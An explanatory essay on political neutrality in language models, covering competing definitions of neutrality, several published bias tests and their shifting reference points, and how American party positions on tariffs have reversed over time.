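# Can a language model be politically unbiased when political positions shift over time?

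## What would it mean for a language model to be politically neutral?

A language model is politically neutral if it does not favour one side of a political dispute over another. Political bias is a departure from neutrality, and measuring it requires a reference point, which can be a midpoint, population or standard, against which to score the model's answers. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, and AI companies have been tuning their models against neutrality tests. But every reference point comes from the politics of a particular place and year, and political positions change over time.

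Suppose a language model tells anyone who asks that broad tariffs, or taxes on imports, do more harm than good to the country that imposes them. At first, the leaders of both main parties agree, so nobody testing for political bias would include the question. Over the next ten years, one party reverses its position, as American parties have done on trade, and campaigns for tariffs. The model still gives the same answer, but a test that compares answers with party positions now scores it as partisan. Whether the model has become biased depends on what neutrality means.

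A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up facts, styles and opinions from it. Post-training, which often uses people's ratings of sample answers, shapes how the model responds, including whether it offers a political opinion at all. The pretraining text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a 2024 cutoff will apply the political vocabulary of 2024 and earlier to the disputes of 2026, unless it can look things up. Developers replace their models much sooner than every ten years, but a successor trained to give the same answer about tariffs would raise the same problem.

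### Five meanings of neutrality

Philosophers have argued about neutrality for decades, mostly about the neutrality of the state. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, calls it a contested concept and says it may require lawmakers to act for neutral reasons or, more strictly, to make laws that affect everyone equally. For language models, at least five meanings are in use.

The most familiar kind of neutrality is a midpoint. Many tests place a model's answers on a scale from left to right and treat zero as neutral, although, as Stray and colleagues point out, nobody has argued that it is. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, gives an example in which the midpoint stops being neutral. Two people want a good in the amounts −4 and 6. The mean is 1, which is five away from each of them, so a state that supplies 1 favours neither. If a third person wants exactly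 1, the mean is still 1, but supplying it now favours that person over the other two, and no number is equally distant from all three. The same problem arises in real electorates, where many people want something near the middle.

Neutrality can also mean symmetrical treatment, where a model does for one side whatever it does for the other. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined neutrality in roughly this way, as helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree, and doing so because the effect is equal. Testers check for symmetry with paired prompts, which are matching requests from opposite political sides, such as one for a speech supporting a bill and one for a speech opposing it. A model can pass by arguing equally well for two extremes, even if neither argument is near the political midpoint.

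Neutrality can also mean giving answers that all sides accept. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) describes one version of this, called maximum equal approval, in which the neutral answer is the one that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible.

A model can also decline to take a position, but staying out of a dispute can be unfair. Raz illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children quarrel and each appeals to their father. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. Raz concluded that the father is neutral but unfair, so neutrality and fairness are different things. Stray and colleagues note that a refusal may have no slant and still not win the most approval from either side. In the essay *Pretending to be Wise*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to people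 who suspend judgment to look mature or impartial when they are not uncertain. His objection would also apply to a chatbot that professes ignorance of something well established.

In the last sense, a neutral model reports what the evidence supports, regardless of the parties' positions. If the evidence favours one party's claim, the neutral answer does too, and the other party will probably call that answer biased.

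People who ask for neutrality seldom say which of these they want. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models as judges to compare Wikipedia's articles with those of Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by AI. Because neutrality can be interpreted in so many ways, the researchers gave the judges a definition based on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. They then repeated the exercise on 100 pairs of articles without the definition. The judges gave exactly the same rating in 86.25% of cases, and in 95.8% they did not flip between a positive and a negative verdict. So the judging models seem to have already had a working idea of neutrality close to Wikipedia's. That makes the ratings stable, but it is not evidence that this idea of neutrality is right, or that models trained on text from another decade would share it.

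### One question, five answers

The five meanings can require different answers to the same question. One example is whether a country should adopt a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, when one party wants a tax of $100 a tonne and the other wants none.

A model that aims for the midpoint would recommend a $50 carbon tax, though the second party opposes carbon taxes. A model that treats the sides symmetrically would recommend nothing, but would write an equally good case for each on request. A developer who wants answers that all sides accept would have to ask supporters and opponents what they thought of several drafts, and could not know the result beforehand. A model that declines would say that it does not take positions on tax policy. A model that reports the evidence would set out what studies have found about emissions, prices and which households pay, and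 the findings might support one party's case on emissions and the other's on cost.

Evidence alone cannot settle questions of values, because people who agree on every finding may still disagree about how much cost is worth bearing. Stray and colleagues likewise treat "do you favor carbon taxes?" as a question of values and "is climate change occurring?" as a question of fact, and they apply their definition of neutrality only to questions of values. Many political questions involve both facts and values.

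Shifts in party positions also affect these answers differently. If the first party lowers its demand from $100 to $20, the midpoint falls from $50 to $10, even though neither the atmosphere nor the economics of the tax has changed. The report of the evidence stays the same. The two essays for and against may need new arguments, but the model must still write them equally well.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

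*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral. It defines neutrality as impartiality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why a model can't achieve this. The ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are political positions too, so the spectrum has no neutral point. Taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger. No one could verify that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. The paper also describes technical obstacles. The people who write and select training data have biases, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased reply.

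These reasons count against different kinds of neutrality. The point about moderates is an objection to taking the midpoint, and the point about inaction is an objection to declining to answer. Neither is a strong objection to symmetrical treatment, for which the technical obstacles matter more. On the objection that neutrality depends on tolerance, Fisher and colleagues allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values. They show that no answer is neutral in every sense and from every standpoint. This is a weaker claim than their title makes, but it still means that a model can't simply be certified as neutral.

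They propose approximating neutrality and describe eight techniques for doing so at three levels: the single output, the whole system across many conversations, and the ecosystem of all the models people use.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model gives no answer | May withhold information people need, such as what their rights are |
| Output | Avoidance | The model says something related but does not answer directly | Can confuse users, or seem to endorse the facts it mentions |
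| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as slanted | The slanted content can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model responds alike whatever the user's or topic's politics | Rules out personal advice |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | May entrench what the user already believes |
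| System | System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | Users may be swayed even when they know |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings coexist | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

Some of the techniques can be written formally, with M(x) as the model's output to a question x. Refusal is M(x) = ∅, an empty output. Uniform neutrality is M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where K and L are two sets of background information about the user or the topic. Reasonable pluralism requires M(x) to be the set {y₁, …, yₘ} of all m reasonable viewpoints. Of the three, only reasonable pluralism requires a list of political views, and its formula doesn't specify who draws it up.

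Fisher and colleagues rely on Raz for the idea of approximating neutrality, citing his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But a British Academy memoir describes Raz as rejecting attempts to base political philosophy on neutrality about human values, and his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) has a section headed "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Iwasa reads that book as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good.

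Whether an act is neutral depends on the base line, the state of affairs from which one counts help and hindrance. Raz held that there are always several base lines and no rational ground for preferring one. In his example, Uruguay has no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but it could sell both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If withholding the commodity counts as hindering the country in need, Uruguay must start selling it in order to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, a country breaks its neutrality if it starts sending militarily useful goods to one side after the fighting has begun.

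The two readings of Raz can be reconciled, because an action can be nearer to neutrality or further from it only after someone has fixed a base line. In tests of language models, the reference point serves as the base line, so each of the eight techniques approximates neutrality only relative to the reference point someone has chosen.

### Whether the argument depends on time

The impossibility argument doesn't depend on politics changing. In a country whose politics never changed, moderates would still hold a position and silence would still favour the strong. Fisher and colleagues discuss change over time only in passing. They mention "evolving social norms" as a difficulty for methods that learn from users' preferences. Their decision tree for choosing a technique also has a branch that depends on whether a question has several debated perspectives. Their example of a question with little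 or no debate is "Should we have slavery?", which an American in 1850 would have classed as debated.

Sorting questions this way is hard even at a single date. The same researchers turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and expected models to answer them directly. GPT-4o did so in 64.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.3%, with Claude mostly laying out several views instead. Both models are now old. The response labels are also rough, since GPT-4o assigned them and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. Still, the gap is probably too wide to come from labelling error alone, which suggests that the two models differed in which questions they treated as debatable.

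Political philosophers have dealt with time more directly. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, accepts that states cannot achieve neutrality but holds that the ideal can still guide them. For Balint, neutrality makes sense only relative to the range of ways of life in a society, and that range changes. Lægaard (2020), in *Accommodating toleration*, explains that a policy that is neutral at one time may therefore not be neutral later, because new ways of life have appeared. Rules that happen to exclude headscarves may burden nobody in a traditionally Protestant country until Muslims settle there. From then on, a state that leaves the rules alone is no longer neutral and has to act to become neutral again.

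*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a study of the political leanings of training text, calls real neutrality impossible because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. Everyone who builds a neutral model leaves out some views, and the principle of neutrality doesn't determine which ones.

The midpoint moved over the ten years, so the unchanged tariff answer is no longer neutral by that standard. It has probably also lost the approval of people who support the party that reversed its position. A developer who wants the model to decline disputed questions now has a reason to withdraw the answer that did not exist in the first year. By the standard of evidence, though, the answer is as neutral as it was before, unless the evidence on tariffs has changed. Lægaard's example applies only partly here, because a state owes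 something to the people its rules burden, whereas a sentence about tariffs may simply be true.

### Four kinds of political change

"Politics moved" can mean several things, which affect a model's score differently. A view is left-coded or right-coded if people at a given time and place associate it with the left or the right, whatever its content.

Opinion change occurs when people's views on an issue shift but the left and right stay on the same sides of it. American support for same-sex marriage grew from a minority to a majority, for example, while liberals remained more favourable than conservatives throughout. In a change of sides, a position associated with the left becomes associated with the right, or the reverse, as when a party that supports free trade and a rival that supports tariffs swap positions.

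A change of weight occurs when positions on an issue stay the same but the issue counts for more or less in what people mean by left and right. For example, a British politician's view on state ownership of industry was a better guide to their place on the spectrum in 1975 than in 2000. A change of status occurs when a question becomes politically disputed, as wearing a face mask against infection did in 2020, or stops being disputed, as slavery did.

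The tariff case is a change of status because the two parties first agreed, and then one changed its position. If they had started on opposite sides and swapped positions, it would have been a change of sides, and the model's unchanged answer would have matched first one party and then the other.

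## How do present tests decide where the political middle is?

Testers use several methods to find the political middle. Nearly all of them rely on the politics of a particular year to choose the questions, assign each answer to a political side, or set the midpoint.

### Questionnaires with a fixed zero

The simplest test gives a model a political quiz meant for people. The best known is the Political Compass, a website that asks people how strongly they agree with a series of statements and places them on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from authoritarian to libertarian. Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs a site called Tracking AI that puts these statements to chatbots every day. A chatbot must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, and may add a few sentences of explanation. If it refuses ten times, the site records the refusal but scores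 the chatbot's most recent earlier answer, so a chatbot that usually stays out of politics still gets a position.

Chatbots mostly score on the left. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, gave the Compass and two similar quizzes to 20 chatbots, ten times each. On average they scored left of centre on both axes. Base models, which have only been pretrained, scored near the centre. But base models often answer incoherently, and random answers would also average out near the centre.

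It is much less clear what a score of zero means, because nothing ties it to the middle of any real electorate. Suppose a quiz has five statements that left-wing people tend to accept and five that right-wing people tend to accept, and anyone who accepts equal numbers of each scores zero. If the quiz writer words the right-wing statements harshly, people with moderate views will reject more of them, and the average voter will score to the left of zero. Rozado concedes that all such quizzes have calibration biases. A tester could correct them by giving the quiz to a random sample of voters and moving zero to their average score, but that average would apply to only one country and one year.

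Lott notes in the Compass's favour that its questions have not changed for decades, which makes results easy to compare over time. Researchers can use quizzes to detect changes in a model's answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, for example, tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. But a fixed quiz leaves out every dispute that has arisen since it was written, and it still assigns each answer to the same political side. If a quiz of that age counts opposition to free trade as left-wing, it will do so even for an American who took the view from a Republican president.

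### The language of two parties

Rozado also used a method from research on newspapers. A 2010 study of American media found that left-leaning outlets tended to use the same terms as Democrats in Congress, such as "estate tax" and "Iraq war", while right-leaning outlets tended to use Republican terms, such as "death tax" and "war on terror". A model's choice of words might show its leaning in the same way, without anyone asking it for an opinion.

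For this test, Rozado collected the remarks of members of Congress from 2010 to 2022 and counted every two-word phrase. He picked the 1,000 phrases most typical of each party using a chi-squared statistic, which is large when one party uses a phrase far more than the other. The Democratic list included "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican list included "illegal immigrants", "religious freedom" and "job creators". The models then wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and Rozado compared how often the phrases appeared in these texts with how often they appeared in each party's remarks.

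The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. For frequencies P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second set of frequencies predicts the first. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means that its language is closer to the Democrats'. At zero, the text is equally far from both parties.

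All the chatbots had negative scores, and so did the base models, though theirs were much closer to zero. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with bias ratings of those outlets by AllSides, a media-rating company. This is good evidence that the method can order texts correctly from left to right, but it isn't evidence that zero is in the right place, because the correlation would be the same if every outlet's score moved by the same amount.

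Zero may be in the wrong place. Rozado suspects that typical Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence", are more common in everyday English than Republican ones, such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, someone writing with no political purpose would score as a Democrat. Two models that Rozado included for contrast fit this explanation. The one trained on left-wing text used far more Democratic phrases, while the one trained on right-wing text used only slightly more Republican phrases. However, Rozado notes that the left-wing model may just have been more extreme.

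In this method, the phrases, their sides and the midpoint all come from speeches from 2010 to 2022. Some phrases go out of date quickly. "Iraq war", for example, would reveal little about a text written in 2026. The midpoint also moves whenever one party changes how it talks, even if the model's text stays the same. Unlike the author of a quiz, a tester can update everything by rerunning the calculation on newer speeches.

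### What readers perceive as slanted

A tester can also let ordinary readers judge political slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans read the answers and rated their slant. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models from seven.

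The agreement between the parties makes this stronger evidence than a complaint from one side, because Democrats had no obvious motive to call an answer left-leaning if it seemed balanced to them. The researchers also found that prompting models to be neutral could make their answers seem less biased and better. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model's answer after such a prompt included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that American states remain divided. This comes close to neutrality in the sense of an answer that all sides accept, although the readers rated slant and quality, which are not quite the same as approval.

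Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. Their ratings of Google's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A few months earlier, Rozado had combined the quizzes, the congressional phrases and two other measures into one ranking of 20 chatbots, and two versions of Google's Gemini ranked as the most biased. The two studies used different tasks and probably different versions of Gemini, so each could be right about what it measured. A claim that one company's model is "the least biased" therefore means little without the name of the test.

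With this method, testers still choose the questions, but readers decide which answers belong to which side and where the middle is, based on the politics at the time they read. If the parties swapped positions on tariffs, a new survey would reflect the change without anyone editing a scoring key. Hall hopes that companies will adjust their models in this way as norms change, but says that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly. Companies could survey small groups and train an AI to predict the ratings of many more people, but in 2025 Hall did not think that AI could do this accurately.

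Hall acknowledges that readers may also perceive a correct answer as biased or a wrong one as neutral. A model that adjusted all its answers to readers' perceptions would soften a well-established finding whenever one party came to dislike it.

### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests that do not use a left-right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Some topics come from the platforms of the main American parties, and others are cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The charged liberal question about the Mexican border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative question includes the claim that the country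 is "being invaded".

GPT-5 grades each answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's political view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so no known answer reaches the test's ideal score.

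Much of this would still apply after a political realignment. A grader can tell whether an answer mocks the user, or passes off an opinion as the model's own, without knowing which party holds which view. Coverage is harder to grade, because the grader has to decide whether a question has several legitimate answers, and developers' rules on that can change. The topics are also tied to a particular time, since parties write new platforms for each presidential election. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which OpenAI updated in October, says that the company uses the test on its models but gives no scores for the successors of GPT-5.

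Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. One pair concerns the healthcare policies of Democrats and Republicans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, checked whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

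The test also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, much lower than their scores for even-handedness. The two results are compatible because two equally one-sided essays still count as even-handed.

Anthropic says the test focused on current American politics and did not anticipate changes in political debate. Most prompt pairs still work after a change of sides or of opinion, because the score does not depend on which answer is left-coded. But a pair that names the parties can go out of date, because a model with an old knowledge cutoff may defend a healthcare policy that the party has dropped. A change of status requires adding new pairs and sometimes removing old ones. A change of weight matters because the test counts every pair equally, and Anthropic notes that an ideal test might weight topics by their current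 importance to the public.

All the models in the 2025 comparison now have successors. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In October the company reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the AI-run website The Stochastic Parrot. The website could not find out how many pairs Anthropic had used, which model had graded them or how uncertain the figure was.

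The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. One outside grader judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and another judged both models even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the uncertainty ranges span 82% to 100%, so the results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but do little to confirm it. A score of 99% also leaves later models almost no room to improve. If the pairs are still those of 2025, the score does not measure even-handedness on disputes that began in 2026.

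### The grader's own midpoint

Language models grade both companies' tests, so the standard depends partly on the grader. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, given the same instructions, agreed on 92% of judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude rejected such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked.

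Graders can also agree with one another and make the same mistake. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, had three models score political role-plays for ten traits, half of them liberal and half conservative, from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing). To check the graders, they wrote three answers. The clearly left-leaning answer scored 50.1 on average, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The three graders gave the balanced answer nearly the same score, but that score was well on the left-wing side of zero.

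The choice of traits may explain part of this. The liberal traits appear to include "nuanced pragmatism" and the conservative ones "moral certainty", so an answer that weighs both sides would score as more liberal because of its style.

Seven of the eight models that Khetan and Khetan tested had average scores between 24.8 and 38.6, which seems clearly left-wing, while Grok's score of −7.8 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the balanced answer is used as the midpoint, those seven models are between 9 and 23 points to the left and Grok is 23 points to the right, which makes Grok look as far from neutral as the most left-leaning model. A single balanced answer is a weak basis for a midpoint, though no weaker than the basis for the original zero.

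### Party positions in one election

A test can use the parties in an election as its reference point. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, compared six models with the eight parties in Sweden's parliament before the September 2026 election. They took 97 propositions from three online voting guides, which match voters with parties by comparing their answers, and added ten of their own. They combined each of the 107 propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and with three wordings (neutral, positive and negative), which made 24,717 prompts for each model and 148,302 in all.

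Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades, worth 2 points if a text argued only for the proposition, 0 if it was balanced and −2 if it argued only against. A model's position on an issue is its average score under the neutral wording, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Its position was therefore

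(2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46,

while the other five models averaged 0.83. The voting guides give each party a position of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each issue. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions over the 97 issues from the guides.

All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. But after a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

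The distances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, which is 1 point away from a mild position on either side and 2 points away from a strong one. Its closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, even if the model favoured no party. GPT produced mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its closeness to the Social Democrats may partly reflect how mild that party's positions were as recorded in the guides.

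The wording of the propositions also affected the scores. No model wrote mostly negative texts about any proposition under the neutral wording, which is less surprising given that one "neutral" prompt asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Apart from Grok, the models averaged 0.83 in favour of a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. To some extent the models were arguing for whatever the prompt proposed. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that agreeing with a proposition is not the same as leaning left or right.

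The propositions and party positions in this test are explicitly dated to one campaign, and the voting guides will have new ones for the next. The result also applies to only one country. Bruinsma and colleagues report that in a similar American test, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Models with much the same tendencies can look centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States. Politics within one country can change over a few decades by as much as it differs between these two countries.

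### The Washington Post test

The most widely discussed test of 2026 applied a simpler standard by checking whether each answer gave arguments from both sides. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in the *Washington Post*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to the models behind the main chatbots. The instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade level. Schaul read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

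GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of cases and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers, even when Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest, but by this test's standard Gemini's two-sided answer was the neutral one.

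OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. Anthropic's own figures partly support its objection. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

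A critic of the *Post*'s report repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Under the original instructions, the results were similar to the *Post*'s, with Claude at 38% instead of 43.3%. The critic then removed the test's conditions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
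| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument. The effect of the other instructions is less obvious. One told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspected that the word "essay" had encouraged the models to argue for one side. Further trials showed differences in that direction, but they were within the margin of error.

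The last step was a filter that kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer marked as left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one marked as right-leaning. The filter removed the question about military conquest because few Republicans support conquest, so opposing it doesn't mean siding with Democrats against Republicans. Based on the percentages, the filter appears to have removed 11 of the 30 questions. Before the filter, GPT-5.5 had given only left-leaning arguments in about 51 of 150 answers, and roughly 36 of those 51 were to questions that the filter removed.

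This filter is a sensible check on which side testers assign to each answer, but it depends on opinion polls from a particular year. If a president campaigned for annexing foreign territory and a third of Republicans came to support it, a question about annexation would pass the filter, and a model that still gave only arguments against annexation would start to count as biased. The critic of the *Post*'s scoring similarly argued that opposition to tariffs did not become a left-wing view merely because Republican leaders changed their minds, since most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs with approval.

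The filter doesn't find the middle either. Suppose 30% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats favour the right-leaning answer to a question. The question passes the filter, although large majorities in both parties favour the left-leaning answer. The test then counts a model as one-sided if it gives only the majority's arguments and as balanced if it gives both sides equal space. The 30% threshold is also arbitrary. And because the critic applied the filter only after removing the instructions, the table doesn't show how much the filter would have changed the original 80%.

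The replication still found some left-leaning bias in GPT-5.5 when the critic had two stronger models grade the filtered answers by stricter criteria. Only 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers left out right-leaning arguments altogether, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, for instance by giving the right's arguments too little consideration. When the graders judged each answer as a whole, they placed 67.4% left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly on the left. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed some preference for the left, and 81.1% were even-handed overall. GPT-5.5's rate of bias can therefore be reported as 16% or 73%, depending on whether neutrality requires mentioning both sides or giving them equal weight.

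Readers of the replication raised this problem too. One objected that a model could mention both sides every time and still choose the left-wing policy whenever someone asked it to choose, and that nobody would call such a model neutral. The reader therefore preferred the idea behind the Political Compass, despite its arbitrary questions. The critic replied that forcing a model to agree or disagree with short statements reveals its underlying tendencies, whereas users mostly see answers in which the model has room to correct for them. Both the tendencies and the corrected answers are worth measuring, and the tendencies matter more as people let models make decisions without reading their reasons.

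Another reader thought that tests should look for bias in how a model reasons, rather than in its answers to direct political questions. A model would be biased if it followed evidence and logic to conclusions that are uncomfortable for one side but not to those that are uncomfortable for the other. The reader thought users would meet this kind of bias more often and find it harder to notice. Testing for it would require matched arguments of equal quality, and someone would have to judge that quality without favouring a side.

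A model that scores in the exact middle of a well-calibrated quiz could be neutral or biased towards centrism, depending on how it gets that score. One model might take a moderate position on every issue, while another might take left-wing positions on half of them and right-wing positions on the rest. Both would average zero, the middle of the scale. If the parties then swapped sides on tariffs, the first model's moderate answer would still score near zero, but the score for the second model's answer would move from one end of the scale to the other.

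## Do "left" and "right" keep their meaning over the decades?

In the United States, the two sides have already swapped positions on tariffs more than once, and such a swap would change a language model's score. These swaps are among the clearest examples of a change of sides, and they bear on a dispute among political scientists about whether "left" and "right" mean the same thing in different decades.

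### The American reversal on tariffs

In the 1920s high tariffs were a Republican policy. Congress passed the protectionist Fordney–McCumber Tariff in 1922 and began to revise the rates again after the Republican Herbert Hoover won the presidency in 1928. *Polarization Lost* (Chatfield, Jenkins and Stewart, 2021) describes how that revision became the Smoot–Hawley Tariff. Farming had not recovered from the depression of 1920–21, and Midwestern Republicans wanted tariffs on crops to match those on manufactured goods. Other industries then lobbied for increases too. Midwestern Republicans and southern Democrats amended the bill in the Senate, but the Republican leadership undid their changes. The bill passed in June 1930 with the help of some Democrats who had won higher duties on products from their own states.

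By the end of the twentieth century the Republicans favoured free trade more than the Democrats did. In November 1993 the House of Representatives approved the North American Free Trade Agreement with 132 Republican votes and 102 Democratic ones. Most House Democrats voted against it, although President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had asked them to pass it. Donald Trump campaigned against such agreements in 2016, put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, and imposed tariffs on most of the world in 2025. In April 2025 every Democrat in the Senate and only four Republicans voted to end the emergency under which Trump had placed tariffs on Canada, and the measure passed.

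Ordinary Republicans changed their minds too. According to an essay from Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, Republicans and self-described conservatives firmly supported free trade and the Iraq War, then turned against both after Trump became the party's leader and repudiated them.

Neither party was ever unanimous on trade, so the two did not completely switch positions. But someone labeling support for tariffs as left-wing or right-wing would have needed a different label in 2025 than in 1993.

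### The argument against a fixed spectrum

A popular graph of American politics places members of Congress on a scale from −1, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. According to The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology*, the average Democrat on this graph went from −0.31 to −0.38 over fifty years, and the average Republican from 0.25 to 0.51. Many people take this as proof that Republicans moved much further right than Democrats moved left.

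Verlan Lewis, a political scientist at Utah Valley University, thinks it makes no sense to say that a party moved left or right over several decades. *The problem of Donald Trump and the Static Spectrum Fallacy* (2019) argues that the content of left and right changes along with the positions of the two main parties, so the scale changes during the period being measured. Lewis also points out in *The Liberal Conservative Myth and Political Science* (2019) that the labels can hide reversals. If historians call one party liberal and the other conservative throughout a century, both seem to have stood still, even on issues where they swapped positions.

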